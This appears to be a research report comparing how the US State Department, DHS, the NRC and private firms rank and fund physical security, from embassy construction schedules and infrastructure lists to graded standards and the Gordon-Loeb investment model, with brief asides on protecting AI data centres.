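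GAO now lists all 13 recommendations as implemented. Posts must verify their property records every year, and since July 2017 a database has tracked security deficiencies and the measures that posts promised in return for waivers. In some cases GAO accepted less than it had asked for, or something different. The department told staff where to find common building categories instead of writing them into its security standards. GAO had also asked for a policy on managing risk, but the department built a website that gathers the relevant information, and GAO decided that this met the intent.

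These updates describe new procedures but don't include a new count of errors. Some of the old problems also appear to have persisted. State Department OIG (2024) found that Diplomatic Security had no formal controls to ensure that posts carried out the measures attached to waivers and exceptions, and that it did not consistently require posts to seek exceptions for substandard buildings. GAO had closed recommendations on both points years earlier.

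A separate set of audits covered upgrades to existing buildings. State Department OIG's *Compliance Follow-up Audit* (2015) cites a March 2014 finding that the department lacked the information to ensure that it funded its most urgent security needs. The risk matrix could identify a dangerous embassy, but officials also needed to know whether to upgrade its doors before another embassy's wall. In State Department OIG's *AUD-ACF-16-20-07*, inspectors recommended a documented, repeatable way to rank deficiencies within each category of upgrade, starting from a complete list of needs. They have since closed that recommendation as implemented.

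### The ranking today

The department is replacing its list of 80 priority posts with a method called the Capital Planning Process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Diplomatic Security, Embassy Construction, and the Role of Congress* (2024), the new process gives more weight to non-security factors such as natural hazards and how well a building serves diplomacy. GAO's *Embassy Management* (2024) describes earthquakes and coastal flooding as dangers to many cities that host US embassies, so there is a good case for including them. But a post's rank no longer mainly reflects its exposure to attack. A post could now move up because of an earthquake fault, and a reader who saw only the ranking would not know why.

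The rules behind two of the old matrix's factors have changed as well. In 2022 Congress allowed the department to use other protection in place of the full setback, and told it to make full use of waivers. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the cost of new embassies and make it easier for diplomats to meet local people. A building close to the street may therefore comply with the law if it has enough other protection. If the department still scores setback by distance alone, it will overestimate the risk to such a building. The current factors and their weights do not appear to be public.

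Outsiders can see some of the resulting plans. In February 2025 the State Department's Bureau of Overseas Buildings Operations (2025) presented contractors with a list of projects arranged by fiscal year and type of work. The projects for 2025 include a new embassy compound in Ulaanbaatar and a new consulate compound in Almaty. The list doesn't include risk scores, so a reader can't tell whether a project came early because the old building was dangerous or because the land was ready.

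## What happens to a ranked list over decades of budgets?

The State Department has tried twice to replace its most vulnerable embassies, and both times it has built far fewer than it planned. The first programme, which followed the 1983 bombing of the US embassy in Beirut, completed 24 of its 57 planned construction projects. GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2018) attributes the shortfall to poor planning and management, trouble acquiring land, delays, rising costs and a later shortage of money. The programme ended in the early 1990s, and the department began very few new embassies until August 1998, when terrorists bombed its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed more than 220 people.

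The 1999 law that set the setback and single-site rules also required the department to rank the facilities it would replace by their vulnerability to terrorist attack. The department judged that about 180 of its 260 posts needed new buildings. It sorted the facilities into groups of 20, from most to least vulnerable, and sent Congress the ranking every year. But it didn't estimate the yearly cost of the whole list or when each project would finish.

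GAO's *Embassy Construction* (2001) urged the department to write a construction plan covering at least five years. The department refused because it didn't know how much money it would get and thought any such plan would be guesswork. GAO replied that companies and state governments plan from rough estimates and correct them as they go. Congress also seems to have wanted more detail, since it turned down the department's request to commit $3.35 billion in advance for 2002 to 2005, which didn't name the projects.

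### Targets and results

The department was right that early estimates would be unreliable:

| Date of estimate | Embassies to build | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | More than 180 | $15 billion or more | 10 to 15 years |
| 2005 | 150 | $17.5 billion | By 2018 |
| January 2020 | About 160 | More than $58 billion | 25 to 30 years |

By the end of fiscal 2017, the department had built 77 embassies and consulates and had 21 more under construction, and the programme had received about $24 billion. GAO reported that the department had built 99 by the end of fiscal 2024, at a cost of about $40 billion. The 2005 target required about ten new embassies a year. The department averaged five a year until 2017 and about three after that.

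The 2020 estimate is puzzling because, after two decades of building, almost as many embassies were left to replace as at the start. In 2017 the department had identified only 72 that it might still need to build, plus 38 posts that it considered too small for an ordinary compound. The department may have widened the count to include buildings it had once meant to keep, but GAO's summary doesn't explain the difference.

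The 2005 plan allowed about $117 million per embassy. By 2017 the programme had received about $247 million for each one, even counting the 21 unfinished embassies as complete. Spending on other buildings explains some of the difference, and contractors' overruns explain little of the rest. The combined cost of 22 construction contracts that GAO reviewed, all awarded from 2008 onwards and completed by 2017, rose by only 6.6%. Their average final price was about $136 million, before the cost of land, furniture and much of the design work. The plan's allowance would have been too low even if every contractor had kept to the agreed price.

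### Why the programme fell behind

Inflation was one cause. In 2005 the department set a funding goal of $1.4 billion a year, with no allowance for rising prices. At 3% inflation, a fixed budget that pays for five embassies in its first year pays for fewer than four in its eleventh. The panel that investigated the 2012 Benghazi attack recommended raising the amount to about $2.2 billion a year, starting in 2015. The programme reached that level in 2017 with help from temporary war funding, but the department didn't plan to ask for yearly adjustments after that.

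The department estimates that the programme has lost $1.1 billion of purchasing power since 2015. GAO's summary doesn't make clear whether this is the total for the decade or the annual shortfall by the end of it. As a total, it would be only about 5% of the money the programme received, roughly the price of one of its most expensive embassies, but as an annual shortfall it would be about half the yearly budget. We therefore can't tell from this figure alone how much inflation contributed to the recent slowdown.

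The department also kept adding projects to the programme, including staff housing in Beirut, a new embassy in Kabul, quarters for Marine guards, and taller walls and guard towers at dangerous posts. The programme also paid for 28 office annexes or existing buildings that the department bought and upgraded. GAO couldn't separate the cost of these additions from the rest. Much of this work presumably made people safer, so a count of new embassies understates what the money achieved.

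The department's other main measure of progress was the number of staff it had moved into safer buildings, which it put at more than 30,000 between 2000 and 2014. GAO found the figures unreliable because the buildings bureau had based them on the number of positions each new embassy was meant to hold, and had no agreed way of collecting or checking the data.

Local difficulties and a shortage of staff slowed the work further. In Khartoum, the Sudanese government held up containers of building materials, and the department had to end one contract and replace it with another, whose cost then rose by 68%. In Washington, the buildings bureau said the office overseeing design reviews had too few people. Three of the five contractors GAO interviewed said they were unlikely to seek more embassy work because of problems working with the bureau. Losing them could also raise prices by leaving fewer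 bidders.

### From a yearly ranking to a building schedule

The buildings bureau draws its construction schedule from the risk ranking. In November 2016 the schedule had five embassies for fiscal 2017, 25 for the following five years, and another 47 with no date. The bureau may move a project up because of a new security or policy priority, or delay one because of problems with the host government or the land.

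The first ten priority projects after the 1998 bombings show how far the order of building can depart from the order of risk. By November 2000 seven were moving ahead and three were on hold:

- In Rio de Janeiro, members of Congress thought the department hadn't properly considered a smaller consulate. The department proposed moving $22.8 million from the project to a new embassy in Abu Dhabi, which was not among the ten.
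- In São Paulo, the Senate Appropriations Committee had not approved the demolition of buildings on the new site.
- In Luanda, the department wanted to build 65 feet from the perimeter, instead of the required 100, and make up the difference with stronger construction. Congress had not agreed to pay for it.

In the same year the Senate committee refused to approve proposed sites in five other cities, including Karachi and Sarajevo. It questioned the location of the sites and the priority of the projects.

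The Luanda dispute shows how a strict standard can prolong a danger. The department said the proposed building would withstand a blast as well as a standard one set back 100 feet, and that no site large enough for the full setback had a secure title. During the delay, staff remained in an embassy the department had ranked among the ten most urgent to replace. The more flexible setback rule of 2022 makes a building like the one proposed easier to approve.

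Protecting a lower-risk post first can be the best choice. Suppose a new building at post A would prevent 10 units of expected loss a year and one at post B would prevent 4. Each takes three years to build, and the department can afford only one at a time. If land at A won't be available for three years, the department can finish B in year three and A in year six. Waiting to build A first would not finish A any sooner, and it would delay B until year nine.

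If A's land will be ready in one year, waiting is slightly better. A would then be finished in year four and B in year seven, and losses up to that point would total 4 × 10 + 7 × 4 = 68. Building B first would give 6 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 72. A scheduler therefore needs to know how long each obstacle will last as well as which post is in more danger.

### Upgrades for embassies that must wait

Most posts can't get a new embassy soon, so the department runs a cheaper programme of upgrades to existing compounds, such as stronger walls, gates, doors and windows. In 2008 it was spending about $140 million a year on these upgrades, according to GAO's *Embassy Security* (2008). The 47 larger projects it began and finished in fiscal 2004 through 2007 cost an average of $2.6 million each. The average construction contract for a new embassy in GAO's later sample was about 50 times that amount.

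The upgrade programme had its own list, which officials derived from the main one. Diplomatic Security ranked all 262 posts by threat and vulnerability. Officials then removed posts due to get a new embassy within two or three years and reordered the rest to account for the number of people at each. The buildings bureau also removed buildings it couldn't improve further, such as many rented ones, and added back some vulnerable offices outside the compounds. A project moved down if the host government was slow to approve it.

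Skipping upgrades at posts that will soon move makes financial sense. A $2.6 million upgrade costs nearly $0.9 million per year of protection if the staff leave after three years, and $0.13 million if they stay for 20. But if the new embassy opens five years late, a post that officials dropped from the upgrade list because it should move in three years would wait eight years with neither the upgrade nor the new building.

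GAO found that the department had built safe areas at 25 of the 47 posts, built new access points for people and vehicles at 25, and improved walls, fences or barriers at 22. It finished 96% of the projects within 30 days of the contract date, but officials had extended the deadline in 81% of the contracts, typically by about four months. The department also credited upgrades made since 1998 with preventing or limiting deaths, injuries and damage in attacks in five countries, including Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. This is plausible, but the department was assessing its own programme.

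None of the 11 posts that GAO visited met every security standard, even where the work was complete. Most stood in dense city districts with no room for a 100-foot setback. Some buildings couldn't bear the weight of reinforced windows, and some host governments wouldn't allow changes to historic façades or the removal of trees. Many posts faced these limits indefinitely, since the department had no plans to replace 61 of its 262 embassies and consulates.

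When money was short, the department delayed upgrade projects instead of making them smaller. This keeps each project complete but can reduce risk less than spreading the same money across more posts. If the first million spent at each of three posts removes more risk than the third million spent at one of them, three partial upgrades would protect more people than one full upgrade.

The upgrade programme still has far less money than construction. OpenOMB's *Embassy Security, Construction, and Maintenance* shows one spending authorisation with $392 million for compound security and $8.4 billion for construction. Much of the $8.4 billion is probably left over from earlier years, because Congress lets the department keep unspent construction money.

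### The cost of an emergency

The department's urgent work at 19 dangerous posts after the Benghazi attack delayed planned projects elsewhere. The delays occurred even though, according to GAO, the buildings bureau's allotment for secure construction and upgrades rose from $808 million in fiscal 2012 to $1.9 billion in fiscal 2013. Some of the new money may have arrived too late to prevent the delays, or the department may have lacked the engineers and contractors to do both kinds of work at once. A reserve of money might therefore not be enough to protect the rest of a schedule from an emergency.

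Whether the delays were worth it depends on the difference in risk. Suppose an upgrade at a dangerous post cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.10 to 0.05, while one at a quieter post cuts it from 0.02 to 0.01. If the consequences of an attack are equal, a year's delay at the dangerous post adds as much risk as a year's delay at five quieter ones. It is then right to upgrade the dangerous post first unless that delays more than five of the others.

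### Sharing the bill among agencies

The single-site rule means that new US embassy compounds need room for the many staff who don't work for the State Department. Before 2005, the money for their offices didn't always arrive with the money for the rest of the compound. GAO found that at nine locations the department had scheduled the foreign aid agency's annex for after work on the rest of the compound had begun, and sometimes after it had finished. That could leave aid workers outside a secure compound that their colleagues already occupied.

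Since 2005, nearly 30 agencies with staff at embassies have helped pay for construction. The department expected their payments to let it finish the 150 embassies 12 years sooner than it could alone. It also hoped that agencies would send fewer people abroad if they had to pay for them, leaving fewer exposed to attack. There is little sign of an overall reduction. GAO counted more than 86,000 US government staff in these facilities in 2018 and about 90,000 in 2024, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same people.

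The fiscal 2027 budget request puts the total for shared construction and maintenance at $2.22 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). The department's embassy construction account would provide $1.03 billion of this, and other agencies and consular fees (charges for services such as passports and visas) would cover the rest. The total is almost the same as the $2.2 billion a year that the Benghazi panel recommended for construction from 2015, but at 3% inflation it would buy only what about $1.6 billion bought then.

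The request for the whole construction account, which also pays for other work, is $1.97 billion, down from $2.01 billion in 2026. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would provide $1.99 billion.

### A yearly list and a three-year building

Recent embassies have taken about three years to build after the department awards the contract. A post scheduled for the fifth year after a ranking therefore gets its new building about eight years after that ranking. Suppose one in ten posts in the most dangerous group drops out each year. About 73% of the posts that get a contract immediately would still be in that group when their buildings opened (0.9³), but only 43% of those that wait five years for a contract would be (0.9⁸).

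A new embassy can still be worth building after its post has become safer, because the threat can change again within months and a building too close to the street stays that way until the embassy moves. The department would do better to choose posts for new embassies mainly by their lasting weaknesses and long-run danger, and to use guards, barriers and temporary closures when the threat suddenly rises. One list updated every year can't guide both decisions well unless officials can see how much of each score comes from conditions that will probably last.

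The loss can be large when a new building outlasts the need for it. In August 2021, the United States evacuated its embassy in Kabul, one of several that cost about $1 billion each. The list can also grow. The 2027 budget request includes plans for a permanent US presence in Syria and Libya, and new posts there would probably rank near the top, pushing others down even if they had become no safer.

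## What other lists and grades do governments use to set protection?

The State Department can rank its embassies and then rebuild them because it controls the buildings, but most of the refineries, power stations and banks that the United States depends on belong to private companies. DHS can put such a site on a list, but it usually can't make the owner build a wall. It also relies on others to report that the site exists.

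### Listing sites that belong to someone else

DHS's first attempt at a list quickly grew too large to be useful. Its database held 160 assets in 2003 and 77,069 by 2006, after DHS asked the states to submit more. The additions included nuclear plants and dams, but also water parks and petting zoos. According to the Congressional Research Service, San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations individually, so the number of assets was a misleading measure of how much each city had to lose. More seriously, the department's inspector general found no assurance that the database included the truly critical sites.

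The National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which began in 2006, produces the much shorter classified list that Congress requires. The list is meant to include only assets whose loss would cause a national or regional catastrophe. CISA, the DHS agency for cyber and infrastructure security, now runs the programme.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) describes how an asset gets onto the list. State homeland security officials, or the federal agency responsible for a sector such as energy or dams, nominate it. They have to supply a realistic scenario in which the asset is lost and show that the consequences would pass certain thresholds. DHS accepts or rejects each nomination and gives its reasons, and the nominators can then send more evidence before the list becomes final. There are four kinds of consequence:

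| Consequence | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | People killed immediately by the event | Injuries and later illness |
| Economic loss | Direct and indirect costs in the first year | A monetary value for lives lost |
| Mass evacuation | Long evacuation of much of a city's permanent population | Commuters and tourists |
| National security | Severe damage to the country's security capabilities | (none stated) |

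An asset must normally pass the threshold for at least two of the four kinds of consequence. Level 1 has higher thresholds than Level 2, except for national security, which has a single threshold for both levels. DHS does not publish the figures. Suppose they were 100 deaths and $1 billion for Level 2. A plant whose loss would kill 110 people and cost $1.1 billion would qualify, but one whose loss would kill 3,000 people and cost $0.9 billion would not, unless it also met the evacuation or security test. Requiring two kinds of consequence makes it harder to get an asset listed with one inflated estimate, but it can put a smaller disaster ahead of a larger one.

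### The change to consequence alone

Before 2009, DHS used consequences to select assets only for Level 1. Assets qualified for Level 2 mainly by capacity, such as the daily riders of a transit system or the customers of a water utility. Officials had no good way to compare riders with water customers, and the assets in Level 2 kept changing from year to year. In 2009, DHS began selecting Level 2 assets by the same four consequences as Level 1.

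The list shrank from more than 3,000 entries in fiscal 2009 to fewer than 2,000 in fiscal 2011, with no approved list for 2010. The energy sector's share fell from about 18% to 3%, while the defence industry's rose from 8% to 20%. These shifts happened because DHS changed what it measured and began to combine some assets into single entries, not because power stations had become less important to the country.

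DHS began grouping assets because hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries in 2008 and caused a national shortage of certain petrochemicals. Nominators can now list several sites together if one event could disable them all and the combined consequences would pass the thresholds. By fiscal 2012, almost 4,000 sites were on a separate list for those that qualified only as members of a group. DHS advisers who visit sites to offer security surveys had no criteria for assessing a group, and one group might contain several dozen sites with different owners.

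DHS made exceptions within a year. The collapse of the financial system would kill few people immediately and force no mass evacuation, so DHS allowed assets into Level 2 on economic loss alone if the loss passed the Level 1 threshold. It also let states nominate assets that had received a specific and credible threat, regardless of the consequences of losing them. These two exceptions had added about 60 entries by fiscal 2012. DHS gave farming its own criteria because a single infected animal could start an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, and the number of food and farming entries more than doubled. GAO worried that the exceptions would again make sectors harder to compare. The farming criteria do have that effect, but the exception for economic loss corrects a fault in the rule that an asset must pass two thresholds.

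### What a place on the list is worth

FEMA divides two kinds of security grant partly by the number of listed assets in each state or city. In fiscal 2012 it gave $294 million to states and territories and about $490 million to 31 cities. GAO tested the city formula and found that adding or removing as few as two Level 2 assets per city would change the relative risk scores of five of the 31. Most of the affected cities were in the middle or lower part of the ranking, where scores were close together.

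States and cities don't have to spend the grants on the listed assets, so although a state has a financial reason to nominate a privately owned dam, the dam may get nothing from the grant. Listing does make a DHS adviser more likely to visit the owner and offer a voluntary survey. The list also helps officials decide which damaged sites to deal with first after a disaster.

### Doubts about the list

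DHS had not validated its approach by 2013. Officials said one assistant secretary had chosen the thresholds. They couldn't produce the analysis behind them because the department had lost emails and programme documents when it changed computer systems in 2012. GAO recommended an outside peer review, which DHS later commissioned.

Estimating consequences is also a lot of work for the people who nominate assets. Officials from 13 of the 15 states that GAO contacted found the process moderately or very difficult. Some lacked the staff for the economic analysis, and two states planned to stop taking part. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that no more than 14 of 56 states and territories had sent nominations or updates in any year since fiscal 2017. Assets stay on the list by default, so when a state sends no update, it might have found no changes or might not have checked.

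By then, nine of 12 officials at CISA, which ran the programme, and all ten infrastructure stakeholders doubted its relevance and usefulness when asked by GAO. The interviewees were not a representative sample. Stakeholders said that cyber attacks were among the most common threats they faced and that the list did not reflect these attacks. CISA officials pointed out that an attack on many organisations at once could do serious national damage even if the loss at each one fell below the thresholds. Water officials had found the list no help in preparing for a hurricane in 2017, because it could include a major hospital but leave out the water system without which the hospital would have to evacuate.

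CISA reviewed the thresholds and decided in 2024 to keep them, but its guidance for fiscal 2025 includes cyber attacks among the scenarios that nominators can use. GAO accepted this as enough to close its recommendation. The change probably helps most with cyber attacks that have physical effects, such as opening a dam's gates. The theft of model weights would cause no immediate deaths or evacuation, so it would qualify only if it passed both the economic and the security thresholds or caused a Level 1 economic loss. An estimate of the economic loss in the first year could miss most of the harm if the thief needed more than a year to use the model.

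### Functions and companies

In 2019, CISA published a different kind of list, which names 55 national critical functions, such as "distribute electricity" and "provide medical care", whose failure would seriously harm the country. Analysts break each function down into systems and then into assets. For example, supplying water depends on public water systems, which depend on treatment plants. Starting from functions makes it easier to notice dependencies, such as a hospital's need for water, and to consider remedies other than guarding a site, such as a spare pump or a second supplier.

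A function is not a physical site, however, so somebody still has to decide which sites to protect. Most of the stakeholders GAO interviewed were not involved with the functions, did not know about them or were unsure of their purpose, and some didn't know where their own organisations fitted in. As of July 2025, CISA had not met GAO's request to document the project's goals.

The next step was to list organisations. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, had proposed special status for the companies whose failure would spread furthest, now called systemically important entities. RAND's *Identifying and Prioritizing Systemically Important Entities* (2023) gives a method for choosing them, which RAND developed for CISA. Analysts identify entities by their potential to affect the critical functions, then rank them by size and by how closely they connect to others. This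 makes sense for software, because a flaw in one supplier's product can reach thousands of customers even if no single building is especially important. It is less useful for physical protection, because a cloud company could be at the top of the list without the list showing which of its data centres to guard.

In April 2024 President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 ordered the director of CISA to identify these entities. The list was meant to guide where the government offered help and where it required companies to manage their risks properly. The memorandum left the method to federal agencies.

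The list's status in late 2026 is unclear. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy and called for states to take more responsibility, but the Congressional Research Service found that the resulting policy documents were still unavailable a year later. Nobody appears to have withdrawn the memorandum. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a guide to new rules on reporting cyber incidents, still cites it as a source for the official list of sectors, but that is weak evidence that officials are using the list of entities. In May, Jamison's *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* (2026) described joint work that was moving away from "legacy entity-level designations" and towards protecting specific defence capabilities.

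CISA released a new strategy on 26 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the agency will concentrate on infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage and help the White House develop a National Risk Register. Executive Gov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* adds that the strategy supports a wider National Resilience Strategy. The register could replace the list of entities or draw on it. CISA has 180 days to produce a plan for carrying out the strategy, so the list's future may not be known before late April 2027. For now, the list probably still formally exists, but a company on it can't count on getting help sooner than one that isn't.

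### Five levels for federal buildings

A graded standard sets protection for federal offices. A truck bomb destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995 and killed 168 people. Within months, the Justice Department sorted federal buildings into five levels and proposed minimum protection for each. The Interagency Security Committee, which brings together federal departments and agencies, now maintains the standard for federal buildings outside the military.

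Officials give a building one to four points for each of five factors: the importance of its mission, its value as a symbol, the number of people in it, its floor area, and the threat to the agencies that use it. The total determines its level:

| Total points | Level | Starting level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | I | Minimum |
| 8–12 | II | Low |
| 13–17 | III | Medium |
| 18–20 | IV | High |
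| Set by the agency | V | Very high |

Some of the steps are abrupt. A building with 250 people gets two points for population, and one with 251 gets three. If its other factors add up to ten, the 251st person moves the building from Level II to Level III. Because the points are added together, low scores can also offset high ones. A small, obscure office with a vital mission and a serious threat would score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11, which is only Level II. Officials can move a building up or down one level for reasons the score doesn't cover, and agencies can assign Level V themselves, but such an office will stay at Level II unless somebody notices the problem.

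Vulnerability is not one of the five factors. If it were, stronger doors could lower a building's score, and the building could then drop a level, lose the requirement for those doors, and become vulnerable again. It makes more sense for a standard to set the level by threat and consequence and then check vulnerability against that level. A ranked list of sites for upgrades does need to include vulnerability, because it has to separate the sites that already have good doors from those that don't.

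Assessors start from the level, then consider a list of possible events, such as a car bomb or a gunman, and can recommend more or less protection against each one. They repeat the assessment at least every three years at Levels III to V and every five years at Levels I and II. In a shared building, a committee of the tenant agencies votes on the measures, and each agency's vote is weighted by how much space it occupies. A large agency can therefore outvote a small one that more people want to attack. If the committee rejects a measure, it is supposed to record that it has accepted the risk.

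### Tiers for chemical plants

The chemical programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007 and was legally binding on private owners. DHS listed more than 300 chemicals, each with one or more threshold quantities. For chlorine, the threshold was 2,500 pounds where the danger was release into the air and 500 pounds where it was theft. An owner with at least the threshold quantity had to fill in an online questionnaire. DHS then decided whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous.

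About 40,000 sites filled in the questionnaire, and DHS was regulating more than 3,000 of them by 2023. High-risk plants had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards on subjects such as fences, deliveries, cyber security and background checks. The standards were stricter for plants in higher tiers. DHS could reject a plan for falling short of a standard but not for lacking a particular measure, so an owner could choose between, say, more guards and a stronger wall.

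Congress exempted public water systems from the rules, although many of them store chlorine. A waterworks could therefore be exempt even if it had the same chlorine tank as a regulated factory and a leak would be just as deadly.

The tiers were sometimes wrong. In 2011 DHS told several hundred plants that an error in its model had overstated their risk, and it moved many to lower tiers and released others from the programme. Some owners had presumably already spent money on protection that a correct assessment would not have required. A GAO review in 2013 found that DHS counted deaths and injuries but not economic damage, and treated all plants as equally vulnerable. Assuming equal vulnerability is defensible when setting a grade, for the same reason as with federal buildings. Leaving out economic damage is harder to defend, since losing the only plant that makes an important chemical could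 hurt the whole country without killing anyone. DHS introduced a revised method in 2016.

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate. CISA could no longer require security plans, inspect plants or check workers against the terrorist watch list, and could only offer voluntary advice. Congress had still not restored the authority two years later. Unless it has done so since, plants have no duties under the programme, even if they were in Tier 1.

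### A fixed attacker for nuclear sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, bases protection on a "design basis threat", a description of the attack that a site must be able to defeat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider, and may arrive in several groups. They can use automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the size of the bombs secret, since a group that knew the limits could plan to exceed them.

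There are two versions of the threat, one for sabotage and one for theft. Every nuclear power plant must be able to defeat the saboteurs. The threat of theft applies to sites with enough material of the kinds that could be used in a bomb, which the NRC defines with a formula:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

Only uranium enriched to at least 20% counts towards the uranium-235 figure. A site with 2,000 grams of plutonium just meets the threshold of 5,000, because 2.5 × 2,000 = 5,000. A site with 1,900 grams scores 4,750 and comes under less demanding rules. An inspector can check this by weighing the material.

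The NRC also tests the protection directly. At least once every three years, mock attackers try to reach and disable enough equipment at each power plant to damage the reactor. This is a much better check on vulnerability than the State Department's building surveys, because a plant with complete paperwork can still fail.

The design basis threat divides responsibility for defence between a nuclear plant's owner and the state. NRC rules exempt owners from designing plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The commission also left defence against hijacked airliners to the military and aviation security, although it requires designers of new reactors to consider an aircraft impact. If the same rules applied to AI sites, owners would not have to defend against the attackers at the top of RAND's security levels, so the government would have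 to take on that defence or change the exemption.

Deciding what threat a site must be able to defeat also involves judgements about cost. GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC had dropped some weapons from a proposed revision of its threat after the nuclear industry objected. GAO considered the overall process reasonable, but said these changes gave the impression that the commission had based the threat on what owners could afford to defeat rather than on what terrorists might bring.

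### Choosing between a list and a standard

To rank sites, an official must compare them all, and a new estimate for one can change the ranks of others. Under a standard, most of the information needed concerns one site at a time, such as its headcount or its stock of chlorine. The difficult judgement comes earlier, when somebody sets the thresholds or describes the attacker. A standard is therefore easier to enforce on thousands of private owners who won't share data with one another. But its total cost depends on how many sites it covers, whereas an official with a ranked list can stop when the money runs out.

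A mistake in a standard can also affect more sites than a mistake in a list. If officials overlook one dangerous site on a list of 50, that site goes unprotected and the money probably goes to another. But all 50 sites may be too weak if officials underestimate the attacker when setting a standard for them, and an enemy who discovers the mistake at one site can exploit it at the rest.

Putting a site in the wrong grade costs more the further the site is from the line between grades. Suppose a higher grade costs $2 million more per year and cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.02 to 0.01. The higher grade is worth the money at any site where a successful attack would cost more than $200 million. If officials wrongly put a site with a possible loss of $190 million in the higher grade, they spend $2 million to prevent an expected loss of $1.9 million, wasting only $0.1 million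 a year. If they wrongly leave a site with a possible loss of $1 billion in the lower grade, they save $2 million but accept an extra expected loss of $10 million, a net loss of $8 million a year. They should therefore spend their time looking for badly misplaced sites instead of arguing about those close to the line.

That advice assumes that the line is in the right place. If it were at $1 billion, a site with a possible loss of $990 million would fall just below it and miss protection worth $7.9 million a year more than it costs. Nobody outside DHS can tell how many sites miss out this way under the national programme, because its thresholds are secret and the analysis behind them is missing. Having several grades reduces the problem, because a plant that just missed Tier 1 of the chemical programme still had to meet Tier 2 requirements. On a ranked list, a site just below the cut-off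 may get nothing this year but is next in line if the budget grows, whereas a site just below a fixed threshold has to wait for someone to change the rule.

Owners may also change their sites to stay below a threshold. A chemical plant that keeps less chlorine is safer if it needs less, but not if it stores the rest down the road or takes more frequent deliveries through a town. Similarly, if a government graded data centres by their number of chips, a developer could split one large site into two smaller ones, each below the threshold, and keep copies of the same model weights at both.

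## How do firms decide how much to spend on which site?

Where no government sets a minimum, a firm has to decide for itself how much protection is worth paying for. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a firm should add to the existing security around one "information set", such as a customer list or a strategic plan. They noted that the model could also give insight into protecting other assets, so a firm can apply the same reasoning to a whole site.

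### When to stop spending

In the model, v is vulnerability before any new spending. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance of an attempt, so a loss of 250 million and a 0.4 chance of an attempt give an L of 100 million. The firm's new spending is z, and S(z, v) is the vulnerability that remains afterwards. The firm chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra unit of spending reduces vulnerability, but by less than the unit before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last unit saves exactly one unit of expected loss.

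Suppose that vulnerability v is 0.5, the potential loss L is 100 million, and spending z million reduces vulnerability to 0.5/(0.2z + 1). The expected loss starts at 50 million. The first million spent saves 8.3 million, the eleventh saves 1.04 million and the twelfth saves 0.92 million. Additional spending stops paying for itself when 10/(0.2z + 1)² = 1, which gives z = (√10 − 1)/0.2, or about 10.8 million. Vulnerability is then about 0.16, and the firm still expects to lose 15.8 million.

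The best spend rises more slowly than the loss. If a second site has the same vulnerability and costs but an L of 200 million, the firm should spend about 17.4 million there, which is 1.6 times as much for twice the risk. A firm that divided its money in proportion to risk scores would spend too much at the riskier site. It should spend nothing at a site where the expected loss is below 5 million, because even the first unit of spending would save less than it cost. (These sums assume that the firm can afford the best spend at every site. A fixed budget, or an attacker who moves to the weaker site, makes the problem harder.)

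Gordon and Loeb also studied a formula in which very vulnerable assets are extremely expensive to protect. In their numerical example, where L is $400,000, the firm should spend money only if vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. An asset below that range is already safe enough, and spending on one above it reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. They illustrate the second case with a firm that wants to keep secret its plan to sell a business unit. So many people may know about the sale that watching them all would cost more than it was worth. A firm that ranked its assets by vulnerability would protect this secret first, even though the money would do more good almost anywhere else.

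### Is 37% really the limit?

For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. To see where the number comes from, suppose that each million removes the same share of the remaining vulnerability, so that S = v × e^(−az) for some constant a. The stopping rule then gives z = ln(avL)/a. Dividing this by the expected loss, vL, gives ln(x)/x, where x = avL. This share is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e.

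The best spend can be below the 37% ceiling. In the example above, it is 22% of the expected loss, and with that formula it can never exceed 25%. The ceiling applies only to spending on top of existing security, and it assumes the firm has no new fixed costs to pay first.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every formula that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. He considered protection that removes the danger completely once the firm has spent enough. If complete protection costs 50 million, the same as the expected loss, and spending z million reduces vulnerability to v(1 − z/50)², the best spend is 25 million, half the expected loss. This case is just outside Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, but Willemson found cases within them where the best spend is arbitrarily close to half the expected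 loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about how smoothly vulnerability falls, the best spend could approach 100% of the expected loss.

An all-or-nothing project is a simpler example. If a 49 million upgrade removes an expected loss of 50 million, and half the upgrade does nothing, the firm should spend the full 49 million, or 98% of its expected loss.

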